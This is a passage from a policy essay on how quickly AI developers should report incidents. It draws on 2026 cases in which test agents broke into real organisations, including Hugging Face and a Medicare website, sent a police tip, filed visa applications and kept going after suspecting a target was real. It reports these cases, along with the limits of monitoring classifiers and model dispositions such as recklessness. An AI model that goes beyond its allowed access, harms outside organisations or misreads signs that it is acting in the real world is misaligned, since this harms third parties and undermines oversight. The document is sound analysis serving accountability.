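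The AI cases took five to seven times as long to detect as Mandiant's median. The comparison is rough, because Mandiant's clients are companies that found an intruder and hired investigators, while the AI cases are a handful that made the news. Hugging Face noticed its own intruders within days. Ransomware also lowers Mandiant's median, because attackers have to reveal themselves to demand payment. The median was five days when the attacker told the victim and 26 days when another outsider did.

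Still, a developer ought to detect an incident caused by its own agent faster than a company detects a human intruder. Intruders hide, and the victim sees only the traces they leave, whereas a developer normally has a complete record of what its agent read, wrote and sent. Anthropic had a transcript of the Philadelphia tip on the night the model sent it, and OpenAI had the records of the Medicare access for 55 days. Both companies could find the incidents in their own records without waiting for an outside witness, although OpenAI had billions of runs to read.

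Each search was also prompted by another company's disclosure. OpenAI reviewed its past runs and found the Medicare access only after Hugging Face disclosed its breach, and Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI went public. Prompt disclosure by one company can therefore shorten the delay at another, which is a good reason for short deadlines apart from any help they give in handling the reported incident.

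The Medicare access happened 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If OpenAI had found it within a fortnight, it would have known that its agents were getting into real organisations' systems, and would still have had time to change how it ran its tests before the attack. It might not have acted on one low-impact case, though.

### Danger without an event

Both cases at least had a date on which something happened. Latent harm also includes dangerous properties of a model that nobody has detected yet, and these may involve no event at all. For example, a model may be able to help design a pathogen although nobody has asked it to, or it may be disposed to lie to its overseers in circumstances that haven't yet come up.

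An ability that nobody knew a model had has no obvious start date. It may emerge gradually over months of training and go unseen until a tester finds a better way to draw it out. The model may not have changed between a test that misses the ability and a test that finds it. Starting the deadline at discovery at least gives a date, but most reporting laws don't apply because they cover incidents, and the company has only discovered a fact about the model.

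Anthropic's investigation of its summer incidents, for example, identified two alignment issues: biased reasoning, in which the model disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic says it had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's capabilities and risks. So the company knew something about these dispositions before it knew about the break-ins. That knowledge would not have started a deadline under any of the event-based triggers in the table, and it would be hard to say which system card should have started one.

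The closest parallel in cybersecurity is a software flaw rather than an intruder. The flaw behind Log4Shell, a security emergency that affected much of the internet in December 2021, had been in a widely used program since 2013. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report a flaw in their products within 24 hours of becoming aware that someone is actively exploiting it, but not to report every flaw they find. This makes sense for software because engineers can usually fix a flaw quickly, and publicity before then would help attackers.

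A fix is less certain for a model than for software. Developers can retrain a reckless model, but they can't be sure that they have removed the disposition, and every copy of the model shares it in the meantime. A rule that started the deadline only at "active exploitation" would also make no sense for a model that acts recklessly without being told to, because nobody is exploiting it. The harm may be the first sign of the recklessness outside the laboratory.

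### Should the developer have known?

One remedy is to start the deadline when the company should have known about an incident. US health privacy law, for example, treats a hospital as having discovered a data breach on the first day it knew of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The hospital then has at most 60 days to notify patients.

This removes the advantage of not looking for incidents, and in principle it deals with the 55 and 72 days. But it is unclear what counts as reasonable diligence for a company that produces billions of transcripts. Hospitals have decades of practice and enforcement to guide them, while AI developers have no agreed standard for how often to review transcripts, what software to use or how many to check by hand.

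In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked Anthropic whether it or Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July. The office also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. According to the letter, Anthropic had not answered the question the first time. Under a "should have known" trigger, the answers could determine whether Anthropic's deadline expired in April.

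Such a trigger would also penalize companies for being frank. In its July post, Anthropic wrote that real-time monitoring of its logs would have helped to find the problem sooner, and that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts more thoroughly. That is useful to other developers, but it is close to an admission that the company should have known, so under such a trigger a lawyer would have deleted it. A company that found a six-month-old incident would be in a worse position, because its report would prove that it had already missed the deadline, and some companies would decide to say nothing.

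A duty to monitor avoids most of this problem if it sets a time limit for each check. The reporting deadline would still start when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. A company that did its checks and missed something would not be late, but one that skipped them would break the monitoring duty even if there had been no incident.

Anthropic's July search is the best evidence that this could work. The company began reading its transcripts on Thursday 23 July, found worrying ones the same day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By Friday it had identified all three incidents in records that had gone unread since April. On Monday it notified Irregular and the three affected organisations, although it had trouble reaching one of them. The notification met a 72-hour standard, although no law required it to.

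The search also missed the fourth break-in, from January. It could not have found the Philadelphia tip, which was then five days old, because it covered only cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found the tip after extending the review to tests that deliberately used real websites, as ITmedia reports. A monitoring duty limited to the kinds of test where the last incident happened would have the same gap.

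A simple rule might require developers to run an automated check, within 14 days, on every transcript in which a model could reach the internet. They would then have 72 hours to report, for a maximum of 17 days if the check works. The Australian government would have heard by 5 July, six days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and Philadelphia's police by 4 August. The 14-day limit is arbitrary, and a regulator could shorten it as the tools improve.

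Developers are already building tools that detect incidents faster. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts activity into categories) that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It therefore detects these incidents almost as soon as they occur. But a classifier catches only the kinds of behavior its designers anticipated. Internet access was an expected part of the Philadelphia test, and filling in a public web form looks harmless, so this classifier probably would not have blocked the tip.

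So somebody should also review old transcripts with newer tools and new questions. An outside reviewer may ask better questions. METR's agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. A law could require a similar review once a year. The law would have to treat anything the review finds as newly discovered, or companies would have a reason to keep the reviewer's questions narrow.

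### The case against short deadlines

The usual objection to short deadlines is that the people who know enough to write the report are also the ones trying to contain the incident, so writing it slows them down. The report will also be poor, because nobody knows much in the first days. A government that acts on it may warn the wrong people or reassure people who are in danger.

Both points have some merit. An official report three days after Anthropic's search began would have counted three break-ins when there were four. A report from Hugging Face on 16 July would have described an unknown attacker. OpenAI's weeks of work allowed it to tell Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, which is probably what the agency most wanted to know.

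But the objection is weakest for incidents that a company finds in old logs. On 12 August there was no intruder to remove from the Medicare website, because the access had happened eight weeks earlier. OpenAI was busy searching its other runs and may have had many findings to sort, but one employee could have written to the Australian government in an afternoon. The email OpenAI sent on 10 September was five paragraphs long, and it could have sent the same information in August with a warning that it was still checking. Meanwhile, the weakness the agent had used remained on a public website, where others could have found it.

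The objection is much stronger during a live incident. On 20 July OpenAI had to stop agents that had attacked another company, and filling in a long form would have taken time from that work. Staged reporting is the standard answer. Under NIS2 the 24-hour early warning needs to contain little more than whether the company suspects malicious or unlawful acts and whether other countries could be affected. The company adds an assessment of severity at 72 hours and can leave the cause for the final report. The EU's Code has similar stages for AI, with updates every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

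Arnold and Llerena would go further in the companies' favour and allow relaxed timelines even for events like the Hugging Face attack. Where quick reporting would interfere with containment, a company would send a simple notice, then a full report after the event or when officials asked for it. They are right that the full report can wait, but the notice should still go out within a day or two, because in July the agents' operator and their victim each had only part of the evidence.

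A short deadline also needs someone ready to receive the report and act on it. OpenAI's email reached an inbox for security tips from the public at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, and Services Australia opened it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. The agency took until 15 September to confirm the weakness, take the website offline and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email. Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, said that the inbox was prone to hoaxes but conceded that the agency could handle it better.

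A 24-hour reporting deadline achieves little if the recipient takes 36 hours to open the message. The duty should therefore require contact with a named, staffed desk, and governments would have to set up such desks. OpenAI's choice of channel was as much a mistake as its timing, since a company of that size could have telephoned.

Companies also set their own deadlines. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. According to news coverage quoted by an Australian official in the released emails, OpenAI would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting third parties go on what the company calls its "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible". The Medicare case was not among the first six reports under the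 framework.

The incidents that matter most to outsiders take the longest to become public, and for good reason, since publishing details of a weakness before the owner has fixed it invites others to exploit it. Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. But none of this justifies delay in notifying the owner privately, because the owner can't fix a weakness without knowing about it.

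### Reports by the calendar

Dangerous capabilities and dispositions need a reporting deadline that doesn't depend on an event, and the simplest is a fixed calendar date. The closest thing in current law is SB 53's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. They are confidential, so a developer can describe a weakness in its model without making it public. A summary could report that a model had become more reckless since the previous summary, even though no law would treat that as an incident.

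Arnold and Llerena add an argument, which they attribute to METR, that a developer has a reason to rush an assessment if it is due just before a model's release. Regular reports aren't tied to the launch date, and they save time because one document can cover several models.

Quarterly reports are too slow for incidents. A developer that found a break-in on the first day of a quarter could wait three months to report it, longer than either OpenAI or Anthropic took from start to finish in the two cases above. Quarterly reports would supplement a 72-hour rule but could not replace it.

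Periodic summaries may be too slow even for reporting capabilities. A developer can finish training a model and put it to work inside the company in the weeks between two summaries, and the summer's incidents involved internal and unreleased models. One way to close the gap is to require an extra summary before a new model first gets internet access without its usual safeguards. This would bring back some of the rush that METR warns about, because the company would again have to finish an assessment before doing something it wanted to do. But less money would be at stake, since the developer would be hurrying to start a test rather than launch a product. The government would also know about the model before the model could act online without those safeguards.

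## What can be learned when only a few companies report?

Services Australia could act on OpenAI's email without knowing how often such things happen. CISA hopes to learn more from cyber reports because it expects to receive enough of them to compare. The reports can show trends across sectors, supply indicators (traces of an attack, such as a malicious file, that other organisations can search for) and let CISA publish warnings that don't identify the victim. A frontier AI law might cover only about five companies, which would reduce each of these benefits.

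### Five developers, A to E

Suppose that in March developer C reports that an unreleased agent made an unauthorised payment through a contractor's account. The agency removes C's name and publishes the rest as a warning. If only two of the five developers were testing unreleased agents in March, and only one of them used contractors, people in the industry can work out that it was C. The agency could also remove the month, the contractor and the fact that the agent was unreleased, but other developers would learn very little from a notice that "an AI agent made a payment it shouldn't have".

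Wei and Heim distinguish open, confidential and anonymous reporting by who can learn the reporter's identity. An agency that receives reports from only five companies can offer confidentiality by keeping the reports to itself, but it can't promise anonymity in anything useful it publishes.

Suppose all five developers report nothing for a year. If serious incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a year with none is as follows.

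| True number of serious incidents a year, all five developers together | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 5% |

A year without reports is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate of up to three serious incidents a year. If developers notice only half of their incidents, the limit rises to six. If all 316,244 organisations in CISA's estimate reported nothing for a year, the same calculation would put the rate below one incident per 100,000 organisations a year.

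Increases are just as hard to interpret. If the true rate is two incidents a year, chance alone will produce four or more in about one year out of seven. CISA expects about 26,000 cyber reports a year, and a 5% rise in that number would clearly exceed random variation, although one large campaign might explain it.

A few companies can still have many incidents. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, September 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were working through a backlog of that size. Most of those incidents may be minor. An agency could examine a random sample of 300, and if none were serious, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the total were. But if the total were 30,000, there could still be almost 300 serious incidents. The sample would also describe only a few companies' models and tests, and a rise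 in recorded incidents the following year might only mean that one company had installed a better monitor.

Indicators are useful when the same intruder has attacked somebody else. If a criminal group tried every organisation in an industry and got into one in a hundred, it would have about 100 victims among 10,000 water utilities. A report from one could help the other 99 discover their own breaches. Among five AI developers, if one were a victim, there would be a 96% chance that none of the others was.

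That example assumes the attacker has no special interest in AI. A government that wants to steal model weights would probably try several of the five, so indicators would be worth sharing after an attempted theft. They would be much less useful after a control incident, because there is no intruder to look for.

### What small numbers make easier

An agency can investigate every serious case when only a few companies report to it. Extrapolating from Anthropic's search gives an estimate of about 70 break-ins a year by the agents of ten developers. If each case took two investigators one month, a staff of 12 could handle them all. With the same staff time per case, CISA would need more than 4,300 people to investigate the cyber incident reports it expects.

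A full investigation can find things that a company's own search misses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the fourth break-in, which its July search had missed, while assembling records for METR. Anthropic might not have looked through those records again without an outside request.

A thorough account of one incident can also settle arguments that statistics can't. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that companies know far more than governments about the technology and its risks, and that observing real incidents can help resolve political and empirical disagreements. One well-documented break-in by an AI agent shows that agents can carry out break-ins, but not how often they will.

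Standing contacts would also take little effort to set up. An office could keep the phone numbers of five security chiefs, and each of them could have the number of a named official, so no one would need to email a public inbox. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans something related: a community for exchanging lessons about AI incidents, and a separate task group in which organisations that build and test highly capable agents would discuss monitoring and containment. However, an office that talks to the same five companies every week may start to see incidents as the companies do.

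Five companies could also agree on a single report format before many governments have written their own. Participants in NIST's May workshop asked for common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a single standard for reporting risks from internal use that would satisfy California's law, New York's law and the EU Code.

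### What should developers get back?

Cyber agencies give companies a reason to report by sending them something useful in return. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024) found that organisations might report attacks sooner if the government shared information more broadly and quickly. This finding comes from a national exercise, so it is weaker evidence than an observed change in how companies report.

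In July 2026 the US government began a more ambitious kind of return with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* describes an arrangement between AI developers, including some that release open models, and providers of essential services. Participation is voluntary, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Government agencies check reported flaws, remove duplicates and help get patches to the organisations that need them. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, one aim was to stop companies wasting resources on finding and fixing the same flaws.

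An agency that receives reports of AI misconduct usually can't send out a patch, because retraining that works on company C's model may not work on company D's. It could instead ask A, B, D and E to look for the same failure. Similarly, when a defect turns up in one aircraft, aviation regulators can order every operator of that type to inspect for it.

The request would describe the agent's task, the test conditions and the effect on outsiders. It would also set the period to search and a deadline for replies. Each developer would report how many runs it searched, how it searched them and what it found. The agency would then send the combined results to all five.

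Because there are so few developers, the agency can ask every one of them to check for the failure. If nobody else finds it, the cause is probably something particular to C's model or tests. If three others find it, the cause is probably something they share, such as a training method or a supplier. Irregular, which built the tests behind Anthropic's four break-ins, also works for other AI laboratories and for governments, so one developer's report about a test supplier could matter to several of its competitors. According to National Law Review, the October practices recommend sharing lessons with developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers.

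A company that hardly looked could also answer "none", so each reply should include the number of runs and the search method.

### Did one disclosure lead to the others?

Something like this happened in the summer of 2026 without an agency. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins and encouraged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. When Anthropic's post appeared, Willison (2026), a programmer who follows language models closely, wrote, "This is turning into something of a pattern." By October, Google and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

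A series of disclosures can have several causes. One company's disclosure may lead others to look for similar incidents. Agents at several companies may have become capable enough to cause trouble at about the same time. Or attention from the press and government may lead companies to disclose cases they already knew about.

Anthropic's statement that it began its review "in response to this incident" is direct evidence for the first explanation. Fortune (2026) and WTOP News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) also say that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, but both rely on Anthropic's post, so they add no independent support. Companies like to appear responsive, which is a reason to doubt Anthropic's account, but the timing is consistent with it.

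OpenAI's news caused the search, but it can't have caused the break-ins, which had already happened. For Google and Meta, the order of events alone doesn't show that OpenAI's disclosure prompted them to look. Matias and Zhang write that developers "quickly identified similar incidents at other firms", which describes a sequence but doesn't state its cause.

Anthropic learned the lesson because OpenAI made it public. If OpenAI had only reported confidentially to a government office, Anthropic might have taken longer to read its transcripts, unless the office had passed on a warning. Agencies that receive confidential reports should therefore have to tell other developers what to check, because confidential reporting could otherwise work worse than a blog post.

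### Can competitors exchange information?

Developers could also warn one another directly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed that developers disclose safety-critical information to government and to one another, with independent experts advising. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub where companies and whistleblowers could report AI failures to the federal government.

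The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep information sharing between companies separate from incident reporting to government. It describes information sharing as continuous, running in several directions and dependent on trust, and incident reporting as a formal notice to an authority after a defined event. It argues that companies would share less if telling each other about a problem could trigger a legal duty to report it. In its slides for the NIST workshop, the Forum says it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

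The separation makes sense for early warnings and minor failures, but less so for serious incidents. If a serious incident fell just below a legal threshold, a government might learn of it months after the developer's competitors did. The Forum says it is exploring ways to share information with government partners.

The Forum's own exchange is narrow. Under a voluntary agreement, members share information about weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks), threats to models (such as signs of an attacker) and dangerous capabilities (such as a model's ability to act autonomously). A badly configured test that lets an agent reach real companies doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, although a control incident might count as evidence of a dangerous capability. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" from the first year, but gives no figures. Its membership is also incomplete,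 since xAI signed the September accord but is not on the Forum's list of members.

Competitors have good reasons to be careful about sharing incident reports. A transcript of an incident might reveal what an unreleased model can do, how the company trains it or who its customers are. Because the Forum has only six members, removing the sender's name offers little protection. Competitors who meet to discuss safety could also end up agreeing on when to release products, which would raise antitrust problems. The Forum allows shared information to be used only for safety and security, such as improving safeguards or planning a response to incidents. It also says that it set up legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

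The usual answer in cybersecurity is an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), often a non-profit, which collects threat information from an industry's members and distributes it among them. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. An ISAC can form with only a few members. Eight American communications companies set one up with their security chiefs as its board and a former CISA and FBI official as its director (ExecutiveBiz, *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group*, 2026).

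Some specialists also support better sharing of information and incidents. When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank work on AI security for *AI Security Priorities*, such sharing came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security services to developers, though the paper doesn't list this priority among the recommendations that most closely match the company's business.

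The telecoms companies, however, are mostly warning each other about outsiders. An AI-ISAC that covered control incidents would ask members to describe their own failures to their main competitors. Staff employed by none of the members could help by turning a transcript into a short description of what to check, so that other companies never see the transcript itself. Experience with cyber sharing under a 2015 US law suggests modest expectations. Inspectors general found that it works but still faces obstacles, according to Wiley Connect's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works but Barriers Remain*.

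### Is a frontier-only duty too narrow?

Most of the difficulties above follow from covering so few companies, which Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argue is a mistake. They write that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. Half of the downloads were of agents designed to work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. A threshold based on the computing power used in training doesn't measure any of this. Matias and Zhang would look at an agent's autonomy, the tools it can use and where it is deployed.

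Anthropic could search its own records because the tests ran on systems it could see, but the developer of an open model has no such records when somebody else runs the model on their own computer. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that deploy models.

Evidence from other industries supports wider coverage. In a study that Wei and Heim cite, about 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and others report on pesticides because the harm can appear far from the manufacturer. The people harmed by an AI agent are similarly spread out.

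Wider coverage would also let an agency see whether AI agents that handle payments fail more often than those that answer customers. With thousands of businesses covered, one that reported a failure could stay anonymous, but the agency would still have to name the model's developer so that other users know which model to check.

An AI rule covering 100,000 businesses that use agents could cost them about $440 million in total. This assumes each would pay about $4,400, the average implied by CISA's estimate of $1.4 billion in industry costs for 316,244 organisations over the whole period. Many of the businesses would have little to report except that the agent did something strange, and an office of 12 investigators could not follow up thousands of such reports. A rule based on "autonomy" would also be harder to apply than one based on a number of calculations, especially for a small business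 that bought its agent from somebody else.

A less burdensome approach would be to let more groups report before requiring more of them to. The aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. An AI agency could offer a short form for businesses and victims alongside the full form for developers. Matias and Zhang also recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier. Voluntary schemes can attract few participants, so mandatory reporting might still make sense for operators whose agents control industrial equipment or move large sums of money.

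Someone would then have to act on the reports. If a deployed agent runs on a closed model, the agency can ask the model's developer to investigate and change the model for every customer. If the agent runs on an open model, thousands of copies of the model may be on machines the developer can't reach. The agency could ask the platforms that distribute the model to warn people who downloaded it, but it couldn't make sure they installed a corrected version.

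## Can a developer be relied on to report a hazard it created?

Victims and businesses can report what an AI agent did to them, but usually only its developer can explain why. The developer may not want to, because the cause may be its own mistake.

A water utility that reports a break-in is reporting a crime someone else committed, though it may worry about its reputation and a regulator may ask why its passwords were weak. Its report is also only one source of evidence, since the intruder may have left traces at other victims. A developer whose agent breaks into a hospital has to report that its own product did the damage, perhaps because its own staff set up a test badly. The developer also holds nearly all the evidence and decides whether the event meets the legal threshold for reporting. If it decides the event doesn't, the regulator may not know there was a decision to question.

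Reporting can also harm the developer. Arnold and Llerena note that while reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. An essay from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, suggests that liability for faulty software may make it even harder for companies to collect incidents. A developer can avoid these risks without lying by choosing an interpretation of a vague law under which it has nothing to report.

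### Makers who report on their own products

Companies that make software and connected devices are in a similar position under EU cyber law. Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act requires them to report security problems in their own products. The duty began on 11 September 2026. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened an online portal for the reports the same day, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

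The duty covers two kinds of event. An actively exploited vulnerability is a flaw that a malicious actor has used to get into a system without the owner's permission. A severe incident is one that damages, or could damage, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or that could put malicious code into the product or its users' systems. The maker reports either one in three stages:

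1. An early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event.
2. A fuller notification, with an initial assessment, within 72 hours of becoming aware.
3. A final report. For a vulnerability, this is due 14 days after a fix or other mitigating measure becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due one month after the 72-hour notification.

The maker must also tell affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. Fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

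The most useful part of this design for AI is the rule on outside signals. Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* explains that a maker must immediately assess any signal of a problem, whether from its own monitoring, a customer, a researcher, an authority or the media. The reporting deadline starts once the assessment makes the maker reasonably certain that the problem exists, even if it doesn't know the cause or the attacker.

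On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Under an equivalent rule for AI, each developer with agents capable of the attack would have had to check its logs at once. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI took three more days to find evidence that its own agents were responsible.

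The first two months of the Cyber Resilience Act have produced more advice than evidence. In Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn’t stop for weekends* (2026), Aurimas Bakas, who runs the compliance company Copla, says boards still concentrate on the product-labelling rules due in December 2027 and neglect the reporting duty that already applies. He also warns that a company counts as knowing about an attack once a customer tells an account manager, even if its security team hasn't heard. Bakas has a commercial interest in manufacturers worrying about compliance, but his warning applies equally to AI developers, where the person who sees an odd transcript may be a researcher who doesn't know a reporting duty exists.

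The Act itself would miss most of the AI incidents of 2026. It covers products on the EU market, which excludes an agent in an internal test. Standalone cloud services also generally fall outside the Act, according to the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The Act probably covers a developer's phone app, along with any part of the developer's own service that the app can't work without.

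A second gap is that a vulnerability becomes reportable only when a malicious actor exploits it. Mondaq's *Incident Reporting Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives ethical hacking as an example of exploitation that a maker doesn't have to report. An agent that departs from its instructions has no malicious person behind it. A severe incident is reportable without a malicious actor, but only if it affects the security of the maker's own product, and a control incident may harm only someone else's system.

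The deadline for the final report on a vulnerability also depends on the maker finding a remedy. A reckless model may never have a reliable fix, so its developer's final report might never be due. The schedule for severe incidents would suit AI better, because the final report is due on a fixed date whether or not the problem has been resolved.

Makers of ordinary software also have a reason to report exploited flaws, because customers, security researchers and government agencies regularly find them and may expose a maker that stays silent. AI developers often lack this incentive, since an agent's misconduct may leave nothing that an outsider would recognise, as the visa applications showed.

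### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The table shows who found each of the main incidents and what prompted the discovery.

| Incident | Who found it | What prompted the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, July | Hugging Face; OpenAI then found that its agents were responsible | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
| Medicare website, June | OpenAI | A review of old runs after the Hugging Face attack |
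| Three break-ins, from April | Anthropic | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Fourth break-in, January | Anthropic | Assembling records for METR |
| Philadelphia tip and visa applications | Anthropic | A wider review of its own records |
| Three break-ins by a Google model, May | Irregular, which ran the test | Unclear, but possibly Anthropic's disclosure |
| Unauthorised actions in a cybersecurity exercise, July | The UK AI Security Institute | The institute was running the agents itself |

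Google's case is the only one in the table that a newspaper brought to light. In a May test, one of its Gemini models got into the systems of three real companies because Irregular had accidentally left internet access on. Irregular told Google at the end of July, but Google did not disclose the break-ins until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them in September, about seven weeks later, according to *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (News, 2026). By then, Google was one of the only AI labs that hadn't disclosed a security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

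Google said that the incidents didn't need public disclosure because the model did no harm and stopped each time it recognised that a system was real. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites researchers to look for flaws and report them. The comparison is weak because Gemini reached these companies by mistake rather than by invitation.

Google's better argument is that it told the people who most needed to know. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* reports that the company notified all three victims and the federal authorities, but gives no dates. If those notices were prompt, Google did much of what a good reporting law would require.

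But by not disclosing the result publicly, Google withheld information that other developers could have used. The *Journal* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had carried on in a similar test after suspecting that its target was real. Why Google's model stopped and Claude didn't is an important safety question. Google didn't volunteer its result even though the comparison favours it, so it is hard to expect a developer to volunteer results that make it look bad.

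Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Meta had disclosed at least one similar incident before Google did, also from a test involving Irregular. So four rival developers had had trouble with the same supplier. Anthropic notified Irregular of its own break-ins on 27 July, days before Irregular told Google. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that this notice led Irregular to check its other clients' tests.

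The record of self-reporting is better than the conflict of interest might suggest. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government, although nobody else was likely to find them, and it published its mistakes in setting up and monitoring its tests.

However, every discovery by a developer in the table came after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, so the company might have found the attack without help, but the alert came eight days after the attack began.

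The table also leaves out any incident that a developer found and kept to itself. GovAI notes that several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements when these incidents happened, yet the public learned of them from developers' voluntary disclosures, breached companies, government evaluators and independent researchers. It concludes that the rules have important gaps.

### Who else could report?

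Outsiders would report some of the incidents that developers miss or conceal, and their reports would also help to estimate the total number of incidents. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year and outsiders report 20, with ten on both lists. The developers reported half of the incidents that outsiders knew about. If they reported half of all incidents, the true total is about 80, twice the number they reported. This estimate would probably be too low, because incidents that outsiders notice are usually easier for the developer to notice too.

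Victims are the obvious source of reports, and automated monitoring clearly isn't enough on its own. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure comes from the operation of commercial services, so it is weak evidence about misconduct by agents. Victims also miss a lot, as Services Australia and Philadelphia's police did.

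Businesses that use AI agents may see more than the developers do. A TechRadar contributor argues that a developer can see what its agent said and which tools it called, but only the business can see what those calls did inside its systems. He wants businesses to publish their near misses, but few are likely to admit publicly that they nearly lost control of an agent, so a confidential report to an agency seems more realistic.

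Outside evaluators can read transcripts without having built the model, but commercial evaluators depend on developers for income and may have their own mistakes to hide. Irregular did tell Google about a breach that its own error had helped cause, but the public heard nothing for seven weeks. Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators to report certain imminent risks to the government. That requirement probably wouldn't have covered break-ins that had ended two months earlier, but a duty to report any unauthorised access to a real organisation would have.

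Employees can reveal what a company has decided to keep quiet. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who tell the authorities about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but it protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An OpenAI engineer who thought the company should have told Services Australia sooner would probably have had no protection, since the Medicare access broke no rule in SB 53 and threatened no catastrophe. To be useful for incidents like those of 2026, the protection would have to cover reports of any control incident and include contractors and the staff of outside evaluators.

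Cloud providers, which rent out the computers that models run on, could see unusual traffic leaving a customer's systems. Sidhu and colleagues list them among the organisations that hold part of the evidence, and argue that no single organisation can see all of it. But a provider can rarely tell an authorised security test from an agent that has gone beyond its instructions, and customers pay it to keep their data private. The largest providers aren't neutral either, because Microsoft and Amazon have invested in frontier developers and Google is itself a frontier developer. Cloud providers are therefore more useful for answering an investigator's questions than for raising the alarm.

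### Tracing an agent to its operator

A victim's report is of little use if nobody can connect it to the agent's operator. A breached company may see a network address, an account name and a list of opened files, but these might lead no further than a rented server. The company then can't ask the operator to stop the agent.

GovAI recommends that the law require more reliable attribution, meaning ways to link an agent's actions to whoever is running it. For example, a developer's network could add an identifying code to everything its agents send externally, and the developer could record which transcript each code belongs to. A detective who received a strange tip could look up the code in a public list, see that it belonged to Anthropic and call the company. Anthropic could then find the transcript and stop the test the same day instead of 72 days later.

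The developer's network should add the code because an agent already breaking its limits might leave it out. A cryptographic signature that only the developer could produce would stop someone else from forging the code to blame a competitor. TechRadar's contributor suggests a similar measure inside businesses, giving each agent its own short-lived login so that the logs record which agent did what.

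These measures fail if an agent reaches the outside world by a route its developer doesn't control. They also do nothing about a criminal who runs an open model on rented computers and won't label it. For that case, a 2023 GovAI proposal would require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. Investigators could then trace an attack from the rented server to a named customer.

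A website's owner is entitled to refuse an agent that is only there to test somebody else's product, even though some developers may object that websites would block labelled agents and make tests on the real internet less realistic.

### Preserving the evidence

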